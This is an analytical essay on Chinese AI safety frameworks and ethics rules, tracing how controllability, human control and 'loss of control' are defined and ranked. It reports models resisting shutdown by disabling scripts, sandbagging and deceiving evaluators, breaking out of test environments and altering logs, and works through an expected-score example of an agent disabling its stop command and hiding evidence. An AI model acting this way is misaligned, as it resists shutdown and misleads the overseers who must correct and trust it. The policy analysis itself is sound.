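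TC260 treats controllability as a property of a machine only in a text box in the chapter on risks. There it discusses models that have reportedly avoided shutdown, and concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges to the "operational controllability" and "interruptibility" of AI. The older lists did not distinguish between these two properties. If an operator can halt a system but cannot redirect it, the system is interruptible but hard to control. The difference matters a great deal for a system that runs a power station or a car, because an abrupt halt may be dangerous.

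Officials have kept the older wording when presenting the frameworks to the public. At the release of 2.0, an official from CNCERT/CC said that it promoted a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" ecosystem for AI development, according to Geopolitechs and China Daily. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that after the release of 3.0, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China was working to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". The frameworks' list of desired qualities has had "transparent" in place of "controllable" since 2024, so the speeches alone would give the wrong impression that controllability is the leading property in the frameworks.

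### The appendix on trustworthy AI

Alongside the fifth principle, TC260 added an appendix, "Fundamental principles for trustworthy AI", to Framework 2.0. It opens with human control, which, in the wording Sheehan and Singer quote, means that those who build or run AI should establish a "human control system" at critical stages so that people retain the final decision-making authority.

The word "critical" narrows this duty. A bank's lending system may handle thousands of steps for every loan, from reading documents to calculating interest, but the item calls for a person only where the decision matters, perhaps before the bank rejects an applicant. The company that designed the system will probably decide which stages are critical. Final authority can also become a formality, as when an employee approves hundreds of automated rejections an hour and hardly has time to consider each one.

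The rule creates a duty to design the arrangement of people and machines so that someone can overrule the system. This differs from 2019, when controllability was a technical quality, and from 2021, when it was a set of rights. A system with excellent technical controls would still break the rule if no employee had the authority to use them.

Jiang describes the appendix as mandating both value alignment and ultimate human control. Alignment shapes what a system does when nobody intervenes, and human control determines what people can do if alignment fails, so TC260 does not rely on a system's good values alone. The committee's idea of alignment extends beyond broad ethical values to content control. In the risk chapter of 3.0, it warns that false or biased training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values and even lead the model to produce illegal information.

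Framework 3.0 keeps the appendix under the same English title but moves it to third place, after a new and much longer appendix on managing the risks of agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, lists two further criteria for trustworthy AI in the new edition, respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

Respect for sovereignty and the right not to take sides fit oddly beside human control, because an engineer cannot build either into a model as one can a stop command. Respect for sovereignty concerns how a supplier behaves in another country, which the 2023 initiative had already stressed. The right not to take sides most naturally belongs to states that do not want to choose between Chinese and American technology. If so, TC260 has included a diplomatic position in its list of what makes AI trustworthy, and "trustworthy"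 partly describes the conduct of the country that sells the system.

Changes to the appendix between the two editions are harder to establish. Sheehan and Singer and Jiang do not mention sovereignty or the right to stay neutral in their accounts of 2.0, but they chose the items that interested them, so the omission proves little. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who has explained the new edition in the Chinese press, gives a better clue. According to OhmyNews's summary of his account, the second edition added the principles for trustworthy AI, and the third concentrated on agents and robots that carry out tasks. This suggests that TC260 left the appendix largely unchanged, but it does not show that every item is identical.

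| Part of the appendix | Evidence in 2.0 | Evidence in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control at critical stages, with final authority for people | Opening item, quoted by Sheehan and Singer | TC260 keeps the appendix; principle 1.5 repeats the general demand |
| Value alignment | Reported by Jiang | TC260 keeps the appendix; the risk chapter treats misaligned values as a danger |
| Respect for national sovereignty | No mention in Sheehan and Singer or Jiang | Reported by OhmyNews |
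| Right not to be forced to take sides | No mention in Sheehan and Singer or Jiang | Reported by OhmyNews |

### The ethics rules of 2026

Two documents from spring 2026 returned to the vocabulary of the 2021 Code of Ethics. In April, ten departments, including the industry ministry, issued a trial guideline on the ethics review of AI technology. Reviewers are to focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). All three appear in the 2021 code. Under the guideline, reviewers have to judge controllability before or during a project.

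It is less clear how the reviewer should do this. People's Daily Online gives examples of matters for review, including the choice of training data, the soundness of algorithm, model and system design, and measures against bias and exploitation. Design could include a means of stopping the system, but this is not among the examples. The guideline also calls for better tools for auditing and risk assessment, which suggests that its drafters thought the existing ones were inadequate.

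TC260's practice guide on AI ethics, TC260-005, followed in May. The official interpretation, as SESEC translated it, lists nine principles:

1. promoting human well-being
2. respect for the right to life
3. upholding fairness and impartiality
4. managing risks appropriately
5. maintaining openness and transparency
6. protecting privacy and security
7. ensuring control and trustworthiness
8. agile co-governance
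9. inclusive and shared benefits

The seventh principle is explained as meaning that control remains with humans. Well-being, fairness, privacy and the pairing of control with trustworthiness all have counterparts in the 2021 code, while agile governance and shared benefits go back to the 2019 principles. Transparency, which the expert committee put under the same heading as controllability in 2019, now has its own principle, so the seventh is plainly about who is in charge.

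TC260 also treats "maintain human control" as a minimum requirement, alongside preventing the misuse of data and paying attention to vulnerable groups. The first ethical concern in the interpretation is a challenge to "human dominance". This seems to mean more than machines taking over, because the guide covers ordinary applications in medicine, news, finance and similar fields, and a later item concerns over-reliance on AI. A person who accepts every suggestion from a chatbot, for example, has given up some control.

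Responsibility for control depends on a company's or person's role. Developers should ensure that applications are transparent, controllable and traceable. Service providers should guarantee the right to opt out and set up emergency intervention mechanisms. Users should use applications rationally, obey the law and protect themselves.

In the hospital example, this division answers some of the questions that the 2021 code left open. The hospital, as the service provider, has to let patients opt out. It also has to be able to intervene in an emergency, using controls that the developer has built in. The power to suspend the system now belongs to the hospital, which can judge the consequences for everyone in the waiting room. Patients who think the system is dangerous can opt out, but they have to persuade someone else to suspend it.

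### Property, right or duty

The table shows how each list treats controllability. A right belongs to a person, who can choose whether to use it, while a duty falls on an organisation or the state.

| List | Place of controllability or human control | Property of the system | Right or duty of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | "Control Risks", fourth of seven principles on research and development | Yes, with maturity, robustness and reliability | Informed consent gives users a way to end the service |
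| Governance Principles (2019) | Fifth of eight | Yes, with transparency, explainability and reliability | Rights concern data and information only |
| CAICT white paper (2021) | First of five, paired with reliability | Yes | No |
| Code of Ethics (2021) | Fourth of six | Yes, in the rules for research and development | Right to refuse, withdraw and suspend |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | In a list of four qualities and in the appeal on risk testing | Yes | Duty of developers to keep AI under human control |
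| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Absent from the four principles | No | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Fourth of six | Yes, in a list of four qualities | No explicit holder |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Fifth of five principles; opens the appendix | Of the technology's evolution | Duty to leave people the final decision |
| Ethics review guideline (2026) | Third of three subjects for review | Unclear | Duty to submit to review |
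| TC260-005 (2026) | Seventh of nine | Duty of developers to build it in | Right to opt out; duty of providers to prepare intervention |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Fifth of five principles; appendix retained | In the text box on risks | Duty of the governance system as a whole |

The Code of Ethics is the only list in the table with an explicit right to suspend a system, although several later lists kept the statement that AI should always remain under human control. Later bodies may have left the right out because companies would resist a rule that let any user halt a shared service. The difference may also reflect who wrote the lists. The expert committee was mostly academic and was writing about ethics, while TC260 writes specifications for organisations that build and run systems, and those organisations can carry out duties.

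The duties are easier to check than the right was, because an inspector can ask a service provider to demonstrate its emergency mechanism but would struggle to show that "humans" in general had been able to suspend a system. However, the duties offer less protection when the provider itself refuses to stop the system. A hospital that trusts its triage system too much can meet the letter of TC260-005 by having a stop command that its managers never use. Patients can then rely only on the right to opt out, which does not protect those who do not know that an AI system set the order of the queue.

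## What Chinese documents mean by loss of control

Chinese writers on AI had not agreed on a definition of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) by the end of 2025. Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote the *shikong* entry in the Tsinghua CISS glossary that December, found no established definition in the Chinese literature on AI and proposed one. The choice of definition determines, for example, whether hospital managers have lost control if they can use a stop command but never do.

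### The Tsinghua definition

Li started from the dictionary sense of control as keeping something within a range. A 2024 Chinese work on command and control adds that the controller must be able to accurately assess what is being controlled and correct the process. Loss of control is then anything short of this, so the stricter the definition of control, the more situations count as loss of control. A bank that wants to approve every payment loses control the first time its software pays an invoice without approval, but a bank that only wants to be able to cancel payments does not.

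Li drew on a passage in Framework 2.0 about AI escaping human control to define loss of control for AI. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it. A delivery robot would therefore be out of control if it took parcels to the wrong street, even if it stopped on command, or if it ignored a command to stop, even if it delivered every parcel correctly.

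The "or" makes this definition much broader than ISO/IEC's "out of control state", which requires a system to be both unsafe and unable to receive or carry out instructions. The robot on the wrong street would not meet ISO/IEC's definition. Under Li's, even a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a shop is arguably out of control, though few officials would treat that as an emergency. But the breadth is useful because the robot that ignores its halt command counts as out of control before it has hurt anyone. The hospital's system would probably not count, since it ranks patients as the managers intended and they could intervene if they chose.

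Li compares control over an AI agent to the "overall" and "effective" control that a state can have over an armed group, which helps with questions of responsibility. If an agent books a flight nobody asked for, the company that set up the agent and planned its work has overall control of the agent but not effective control of the booking.

The analogy is less helpful for deciding when control has been lost. Lawyers use these tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group did, so they look at past support, planning and orders, not at whether the state could call the group off now. Under the overall control test, a company could therefore still have control of an agent that ignores its stop command. Under the effective control test, every agent that chooses its own steps would be out of control from the start.

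Li's entry ends with a sketch that plots the level of control against risk and marks loss of control and absolute control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

### Four uses of *shikong*

TC260's Framework 1.0 uses "loss of control" for a system that fails because of improper use or an external attack. It lists this with degraded performance and interruption as a danger to people's safety and property when AI is used in finance, energy, telecommunications or traffic. For example, if an attacker takes over a city's traffic lights, the city loses control of them to another person. Loss of control in this sense doesn't require the AI to have aims of its own, and the remedies are ordinary cybersecurity and careful operation.

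An agent can also drift away from its set behaviour without an attacker. Li quotes a 2025 white paper on the safety governance of AI agents, which defines "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) as an agent leaving its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences. The white paper gives three causes:

- a mismatch in the objective function, the quantity that the agent is built to maximise
- a failure to manage resources
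- "evolutionary drift", which presumably means that the agent's behaviour changes as it develops

A warehouse agent rewarded for speed, for example, might drive its robots too fast for the people working beside them. In May 2026 Chinese regulators also named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The law scholar Wen Yuheng said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that physical consequences now receive so much attention because what agents do in cyberspace spills over into the physical world, whereas people used to project their real-world activities into cyberspace.

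In Framework 2.0, *shikong* also covers extremists gaining weapons knowledge through an AI system that may be obeying its user. TC260 addresses this danger and that of a runaway system together, in a passage on international consensus about "loss-of-control risks". The passage first calls for tighter controls on the end use of AI in weapons-related fields, to prevent misuse, then recommends principles for trustworthy AI and regular tests by developers for a potential loss of control.

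More mentions of *shikong* ("loss of control") do not necessarily mean more worry about AI escaping its operators. In TC260's vocabulary, the word also covers a terrorist who misuses an open model to design a weapon. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 showed growing concern about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, but TC260's use of the word means that these two categories overlap.

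The most dramatic use concerns AI that competes with humans for power. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI might acquire external resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. In version 2.0, the committee added a sudden leap in intelligence and moved self-awareness into the heading. The Chinese heading uses the phrase "escaping human control" (脱离人类控制) instead of *shikong*, but the fifth principle of the same edition uses *shikong* for risks that threaten human survival.

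Framework 2.0 also calls for monitoring and emergency response to keep loss-of-control incidents from happening or growing. *Shikong* covers both incidents that an emergency team can contain and struggles for control that humans have already lost, so a reader has to check in each case whether people could still recover control.

Outside the frameworks, "loss of control" can refer to AI development as a whole rather than to a particular system. In September 2026 the state-run newspaper Global Times argued that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The newspaper was using the term to criticise American policy.

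### The wording in Framework 3.0

The 2026 edition gives agents that misbehave a much larger place, while the older meanings survive to different degrees.

| Use of *shikong* | Earlier wording | Wording in Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A system fails through misuse or attack | Loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks (1.0) | A single robot's loss of control (单体失控) can spread through a group; malicious intruders are a separate cause |
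| An agent drifts from its set behaviour | "Behavioural loss of control" (2025 white paper) | "Loss of control of agent behaviour" (智能体行为失控); behaviour that "deviates from expectations" |
| Weapons knowledge spreads | Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities (2.0) | Exact wording unconfirmed; OhmyNews reports that 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks discussed in the United States |
| AI contends with humans for power | Leap in intelligence, self-awareness, struggle for control (2.0) | AI may "escape human control"; whether the detailed entry keeps "self-awareness" is unconfirmed |

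In the most informative entry, on behaviour that deviates from expectations, TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

An accompanying text box describes cases reported in the industry. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. OhmyNews lists the cases of models deceiving evaluators and refusing to shut down among the new elements of this edition. In its 2024 catalogue of risks,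 TC260 named only one of the behaviours in this entry, the acquisition of outside resources, and treated it as a future danger.

TC260 also added a longer-term concern in the preface. It sees signs that models are improving themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next, and asks people to watch whether the pace and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. The committee is warning about losing control of AI development, which could happen even if every individual system still obeyed its operator.

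### From a leap in intelligence to a struggle for control

The passage in Framework 2.0 is only one sentence long in Chinese, but it implies an argument with five steps:

1. An AI system undergoes a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence.
2. The system obtains outside resources on its own and copies itself.
3. The system becomes self-aware.
4. The system seeks external power.
5. The system competes with humans for control.

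In the Chinese text, TC260 lists the steps with commas between them and says only that such a development cannot be ruled out. It does not say that each step causes the next. The English version quoted in the glossary reads more like a causal theory, in which the leap "enables" the AI to gather resources, copy itself and develop self-awareness, and this "could drive" it to seek power.

The leap in intelligence is the least certain step in the argument, which may hold without it. The preface to 3.0 describes accelerating progress, which is compatible with a gradual path. On that path, officials would probably see smaller failures before any struggle for control. One such failure is acquiring resources without permission, which TC260 now lists among the risks of current models.

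Copying matters because it makes a system harder to stop, since shutting down one copy leaves the others running. But copying does not show that a program is aware of itself, because computer worms also copy themselves and nobody thinks they are conscious.

TC260 does not explain why a system that has gathered resources and copied itself would become self-aware, or why a self-aware system would want power. It seems to assume, as fiction often does, that anything self-aware will want to survive and be independent. But many people are self-aware and have no great desire for power, and an AI could conceivably be self-aware and content to be switched off.

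The last step also assumes that humans hold what the system needs or could stop it from reaching its goal. A system could seek computing power or money without conflict if there were enough for everyone. But humans could nearly always stop it while they keep a working stop command.

### A system that resists without being aware

A system does not need self-awareness to resist its operators. Suppose a company uses an agent to transfer a large database overnight. The agent scores 1 if it finishes the transfer and 0 if it doesn't, and its program always selects the plan with the highest expected score. If no one intervenes, the agent finishes with probability *p*. The probability that an engineer sends a stop command before it finishes is *s*.

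If the agent leaves the stop command in working order, its expected score is *p*(1 − *s*). If it first disables the script that carries out the command, the expected score is *p*. Disabling the script therefore raises the expected score by *ps*. With *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.2, it rises from 0.72 to 0.9.

The company could subtract a penalty *c* whenever it discovers that the agent has disabled the script, which happens with probability *d*. The agent then leaves the script alone only if the expected penalty, *dc*, is larger than *ps*, which is 0.18. A penalty of 0.5 is enough if the company always finds out. If it finds out only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to 0.05 and the agent disables the script. An agent that can edit its own activity log can lower *d*, so it can also gain by hiding the evidence.

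The agent could make this calculation without awareness, a wish to survive or hostility to the engineer. The company specified the goal badly. It wanted both a finished transfer and an agent it could stop, but rewarded only the transfer.

Real AI models do not necessarily calculate expected scores in this way, so the example shows only that such behaviour is possible. Tests and incidents provide the evidence that it happens. In the cases that TC260 describes, models disabled shutdown scripts in order to continue their tasks. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026), describes how agents under test at the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in July 2026. Investigators from the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the attack grew out of the agents' search for ways to cheat or alter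 the program that scored them. The article compares the agents to a student who cannot solve an exam question and breaks into the examiners' office.

Some Chinese experts also distinguish between harm and awareness. Hu Naying (2026), deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, discussed recent cases in the article *AI越界警示*. In one, a model created false identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and changed its activity records when people questioned it. Hu wrote that such incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious, and that behaviour resembling deception can do real harm even though it does not show human-like intent.

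Hu explains that models may exploit loopholes to appear to succeed if developers reward them too much for completing tasks and do too little to constrain how they complete them. This explanation also fits the database example. Hu adds that a model may recognise a risk and carry on regardless. The article also cautions that some tests ran without the safeguards of public products, so the results do not translate directly into everyday risk.

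Disabling a script is very different from competing with humanity for power, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" thought experiment suggests how the two might be connected. An extremely powerful system is told to make as many paperclips as possible and, without adequate limits, uses every available resource to do so, regardless of the effect on people. The Bulgarian site Taralej, in its version of an Associated Press story, stresses that the thought experiment illustrates a problem and does not predict the future. Resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a system could take power from people without valuing power for its own sake.

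A conflict on that scale would require abilities that current systems appear to lack. Lianhe Zaobao cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, which limits the term "full loss of control" to cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The report found that existing AI did not have all the abilities required. Self-awareness would not give systems the missing abilities.

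TC260's argument therefore does not need self-awareness. A very capable system with a badly specified goal and access to resources would be enough. Li took the passage in 2.0 as a starting point but left self-awareness out of the definition. *Safety Security Framework* (2025) also leaves it out, defining loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

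If officials treated self-awareness as the sign that AI had become dangerous, they would be waiting for something that no accepted test can detect. Meanwhile, a system could be disabling stop commands and acquiring passwords, both of which engineers can detect.

### In defence of the wording

A defender of TC260 could reply that "self-awareness" here only means that a system has information about itself and its situation and uses it in its plans, which is more modest than consciousness. The agent in the database example needs some of this, because to work out that disabling the script will help, it has to represent that a stop command would end its own work.

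Some evidence supports this reading. In Framework 2.0, TC260 put quotation marks around "self-awareness" in the Chinese heading, which may signal that the term is figurative. It also uses other mental terms loosely. Framework 3.0 warns that agents pursuing legitimate tasks may "spontaneously" form an intention to launch a cyberattack, without suggesting that they are conscious. TC260's example of models that perform worse once they detect a test also involves self-awareness in the limited sense, because the model has to recognise its situation.

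This reading is still charitable, because the heading speaks of self-awareness "awakening" (觉醒), which suggests much more than a model having information about its situation, and the sentence below it uses the term without quotation marks. An agent does not always need even limited self-awareness to resist being shut down. It could learn by trial and error that deleting a certain file leads to higher scores, without representing that the file has anything to do with shutting it down. But it would need to understand its situation better to defeat a stop mechanism it had never encountered, so limited self-awareness makes resistance more flexible and probably more dangerous.

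TC260 also has a good defence of Framework 3.0, which is that the passage covers only the most extreme case and the framework deals separately with models that break rules to complete their tasks. The same defence does not work for 1.0, in which TC260 attributed ordinary loss of control to misuse and attacks. The only entry in 1.0 about AI acting against people on its own initiative was the one that included self-awareness, so that edition had no clear place for a system without awareness that resisted being stopped because of a badly specified goal.

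## Where the TC260 frameworks place the risk of AI escaping human control

In 2024, TC260 listed the risk of AI escaping human control last in its catalogue, among the ethical effects of using AI. By 2026 it had split the risk up, leaving the distant scenario of escape in the last category but listing models that refuse to shut down fourth in the catalogue. Placement matters because TC260 matches countermeasures to categories, so a risk's category partly determines who has to act.

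### The last of 26 risks

TC260 sorted the risks in Framework 1.0 into two categories. Inherent risks come from the models, the data and the systems that run them. Application risks come from the use of AI, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Wen Yuheng also named two categories when describing Framework 1.0 to CCTV News. TC260 added a third category, derivative risks, in 2025.

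Each of the two categories has thirteen entries. "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", numbered 3.2.4(c), is in the ethical group and is the last of the 26. The two entries before it are on discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide" between regions, and then on AI changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

These risks are an odd grouping. AI can change people's views on having children while every system works as its makers intended, and the change may take decades. An AI system that copies itself and tries to seize control has gone wrong in a way that an engineer might be able to find and fix, so it has more in common with the inherent risks, such as models that make unpredictable decisions.

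A table at the end of the first edition matches each risk with countermeasures. The only technical measure TC260 listed for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control. These sectors include government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health. TC260 listed the same measure for disruption of the traditional social order, so the first edition has no technical measure specifically for loss of control.

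Suppose an electricity company uses AI to balance its grid. With a good emergency plan, its engineers can disconnect the AI and run the grid by hand, which is enough if the AI stays on the company's computers. But in TC260's scenario, an AI acquires outside resources and copies itself. If a copy is running on rented servers in another country, the company cannot use this plan to shut it down. The measure also places no requirements on a developer whose model has not yet entered a key sector.

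The table adds broader governance measures for all application risks, including training specialists, educating the public and cooperating with other countries. The measure most relevant to loss of control is tiered management, under which the authorities would register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold and require that they be protected throughout their life cycle. The authorities could then register a powerful model before anyone uses it in a hospital or power station, but TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

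TC260 also called for emergency plans, drills and the sharing of information about incidents, and for research on how to correct errors in AI decisions. Both are among the document's most useful measures for addressing loss of control, but TC260 matched them to inherent risks, whereas it treated uncontrollable AI as an ethical effect of applications.

The first edition does contain a duty of human control, in its guidelines for users in key areas. These users should supervise AI and keep it under human authorisation and control. They should also record cases in which staff reject an AI decision, and be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Service providers should support this supervision.

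The ten guidelines for developers cover reliable alignment, testing and the ability to return to an earlier version of a product, but not building a way to stop the system. A hospital that buys an AI system therefore has to control it but depends on the developer for the means to do so.

### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Framework 2.0 appears to have moved the risk of AI escaping human control into its new derivative category along with the other ethical risks, since TC260 lists it among the derivative risks in the third edition.

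The Chinese term for this category, *yansheng* (衍生), means arising from something else. In the English contents of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls the risks "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in the heading for their countermeasures. The Chinese term does not imply that the risks are less important, though an English reader could easily take "secondary" that way.

The second edition also has countermeasures aimed at loss of control itself. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in "extreme situations". Like the circuit breakers in household wiring and stock exchanges, an AI circuit breaker would automatically halt a system when some measurement passed a limit. One-click control would let a person halt it with a single command.

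Operators need both mechanisms because each can miss failures that the other could catch. A circuit breaker can stop an agent that suddenly opens thousands of network connections while everyone is asleep, but only if an engineer thought to set a limit on connections. A person with a one-click control can respond to something that nobody predicted, but has to notice it first.

Neither mechanism works if the AI system can disable it, as the database agent could in the earlier example. Hu Naying of CAICT similarly argues that instructing a model to stay offline or within its authority is no substitute for network isolation and access controls. Hu recommends safeguards that operate independently of the model, including network isolation, minimal permissions, detection of abnormal behaviour and independent audits. A circuit breaker that also operated independently of the model could work even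 if the model resisted it.

Open-weight models are harder to stop than models that run only on the developer's servers, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models. They found its countermeasure unsatisfying because TC260 asked only for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

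In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that no one can repair every copy at once. Each operator could still install a circuit breaker, but a malicious operator would not. This gap is serious for China because, as Outlook India reports, Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models.

In 2.0, TC260 recommended that developers test regularly for loss of control before an emergency occurs, whereas the only technical measure in 1.0 dealt with emergencies in organisations that use AI. Together with the appendix on trustworthy AI, the second edition has a measure for each point at which control could fail: tests before use, human decisions during use and an emergency stop if those fail. The tests are not legally required.

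### One risk in three categories

Framework 3.0 keeps the three categories but describes different parts of the loss-of-control problem in each. In the introduction to the risk chapter, TC260 explains derivative risks as the effects of a science that imitates, extends and expands human intelligence. It writes that AI affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and "may even" escape human control. The word "even" (甚至) marks loss of control as the extreme case in a category that otherwise consists of broad effects on society.

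TC260 places behaviour that might lead to escape in the inherent category, under model risks. Entry 2.1.1(d), on models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions, comes directly after the entries on false output, unreliable safety mechanisms and attacks that use malicious prompts. TC260 thus treats a refusal to shut down as a defect of the model, as it does false output.

The application category covers the risks that arise when people give such a model tools. TC260 warns that agents may misunderstand a user's intent, leave their planned path or have their goals hijacked. A separate cybersecurity entry, 2.2.3(c), covers agents that launch attacks on their own, which in severe cases could cause large incidents without warning.

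An accompanying text box explains that faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations because agents can now access networks, run programs and handle files. This can happen when the limits on a model's behaviour, its isolation from outside systems and the monitoring of its actions are all too weak.

The new arrangement is more useful to engineers, who can test whether a model obeys a stop command but not whether AI will one day compete with humanity. It also corrects the main oddity of the first edition by treating uncontrolled behaviour as a property of models. But a single incident can fall into all three categories. An agent might ignore a stop command, use a stolen password to enter another company's network and then copy itself to unmonitored computers. The developer, the company using the agent and the government could each regard the most serious part as someone else's responsibility.

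TC260 again gives each risk category its own section of countermeasures in the third edition. In the Chinese text, the section on derivative risks is about one page long, compared with about three pages for application risks and two for inherent risks. In public, the drafters have mostly talked about testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News that testers should adjust the content, scope and scenarios of tests as the technology changes. Li also described three layers of assessment, in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

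The three layers make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. They do less against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because it could mislead the company, the outside tester and the regulator in the same way. Hu's suggestions address this better. An agent's abnormal actions can be hidden among many normal ones, so an evaluator who sees only the final answer may miss them. Hu therefore calls for monitoring after release, and for new assessments after a major update or whenever the model gets new tools or wider permissions.

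In its preface, TC260 assigns no countermeasure to its broadest warning, which is about AI that improves itself. Its list of inherent risks also omits self-improving AI, although it includes the smaller failures of individual models. Circuit breakers would not help much, because they stop one system and the warning concerns the speed of the whole field. A suitable measure would have to limit how quickly developers train or release more capable models, or at least require them to report how much of that work AI is doing.

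### Five grades of risk

The categories describe where a risk comes from, and separate grades describe how serious it is. In 1.0, TC260 proposed that the authorities grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses. In 2.0 it settled on three factors, which Sheehan and Singer list as the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. The five grades, which run from low to extremely serious, also date from 2.0, although OhmyNews presents them as new in 3.0.

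In the third edition, TC260 repeats the three factors in principle 1.2 and says that countermeasures should match the grade. CCTV News reports that the new edition emphasizes this matching more than the earlier ones did. According to OhmyNews, industries are to write their own detailed rules because the same factor means different things in different industries. For example, an AI system serving a thousand people would be small for an online shop but large for an intensive care ward.

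Principle 1.2 gives no weights for the three factors, and the choice matters a great deal for loss of control. Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 5 for an AI system that runs the pumps in a city's water supply. The use gets a 5 because a mistake could leave the city without safe water. The level of intelligence gets a 3 because the system chooses pump settings but cannot change its goals. The scale gets a 3 because the system serves one city.

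The system is in grade 4 if the regulator rounds the average score, and in grade 5 if the regulator uses the highest score. The table compares this system with three others. All the scores and both ways of combining them are invented for illustration.

| AI system | Use | Intelligence | Scale | Grade by average | Grade by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a city's water pumps | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
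| Runs the pumps and can rewrite its own software | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers questions for a small shop | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highly capable model under test in a laboratory | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The second row shows that the risk of losing control can change greatly without affecting the grade. A pump system that can rewrite its own software is much harder to oversee, but its grade stays the same under both methods because the danger to the water supply had already made it high. The regulator would need to check the intelligence score separately to see that the system now requires stronger means of stopping it.

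Averaging the scores gives the laboratory model the same grade as the shop's chatbot, because the laboratory model has no customers and no important job yet. This is dangerous because a model can cause harm before it is deployed, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. Using the highest score avoids this problem, but it would also put a very capable model in the top grade when it only corrects one person's spelling. An industry regulator might reasonably object that this wastes attention.

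Hu proposes grading models instead by their capability and the harm they could do. To judge the likely harm, evaluators should also consider which systems the model is connected to and what permissions it has. The laboratory model would get a high grade if it could reach the internet and a lower one if it was properly isolated. Hu also observes that Chinese methods for evaluating the development stage and high-risk autonomous abilities still need work. A grading system based on applications is likely to have the same weakness, because it works best once the AI is in use. The formal grading standard that TC260 set out to draft after the second edition could settle how regulators combine the factors.

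### Whether a late place means low priority

The frameworks list AI escaping human control late among the risks, which could mean that Chinese officials consider it remote. Version 1.0 supports this reading because it places the danger "in the future" and offers only one countermeasure, which is borrowed. TC260 also calls innovation the first priority in the principles of version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave development opportunities more weight than risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

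Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, recently told CCTV News about two gaps in compliance work. The first was a lack of regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. The second was in coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. Neither gap involved a model that resists human control, although Wang was discussing compliance, not all AI risks.

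The OhmyNews article suggests why the risk might rank low. It argues that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of the state and society. On this view, American export controls are also a risk, and the loss of human control is only one of several ways in which order could break down. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, described a narrower difference to Outlook India, saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

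However, a risk's position in the catalogue is weak evidence of its priority, because TC260 arranges risks by source. In the first edition, false output is fifth, employees carelessly entering confidential information into chatbots is 16th, and AI that helps people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is 21st. TC260 surely did not consider leaks by careless employees more dangerous than biological weapons. A risk may come last only because it did not fit anywhere else.

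Those who see a higher priority can point to the fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, and to the appendix on trustworthy AI, which opens with human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, regards the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important changes in 2.0. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong as writing that it brought existential risks, including AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour, "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun went further, seeing the main aim of governance shifting towards human control. Outlook India reports that another expert interpretation, on the CAC's website, refers to a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

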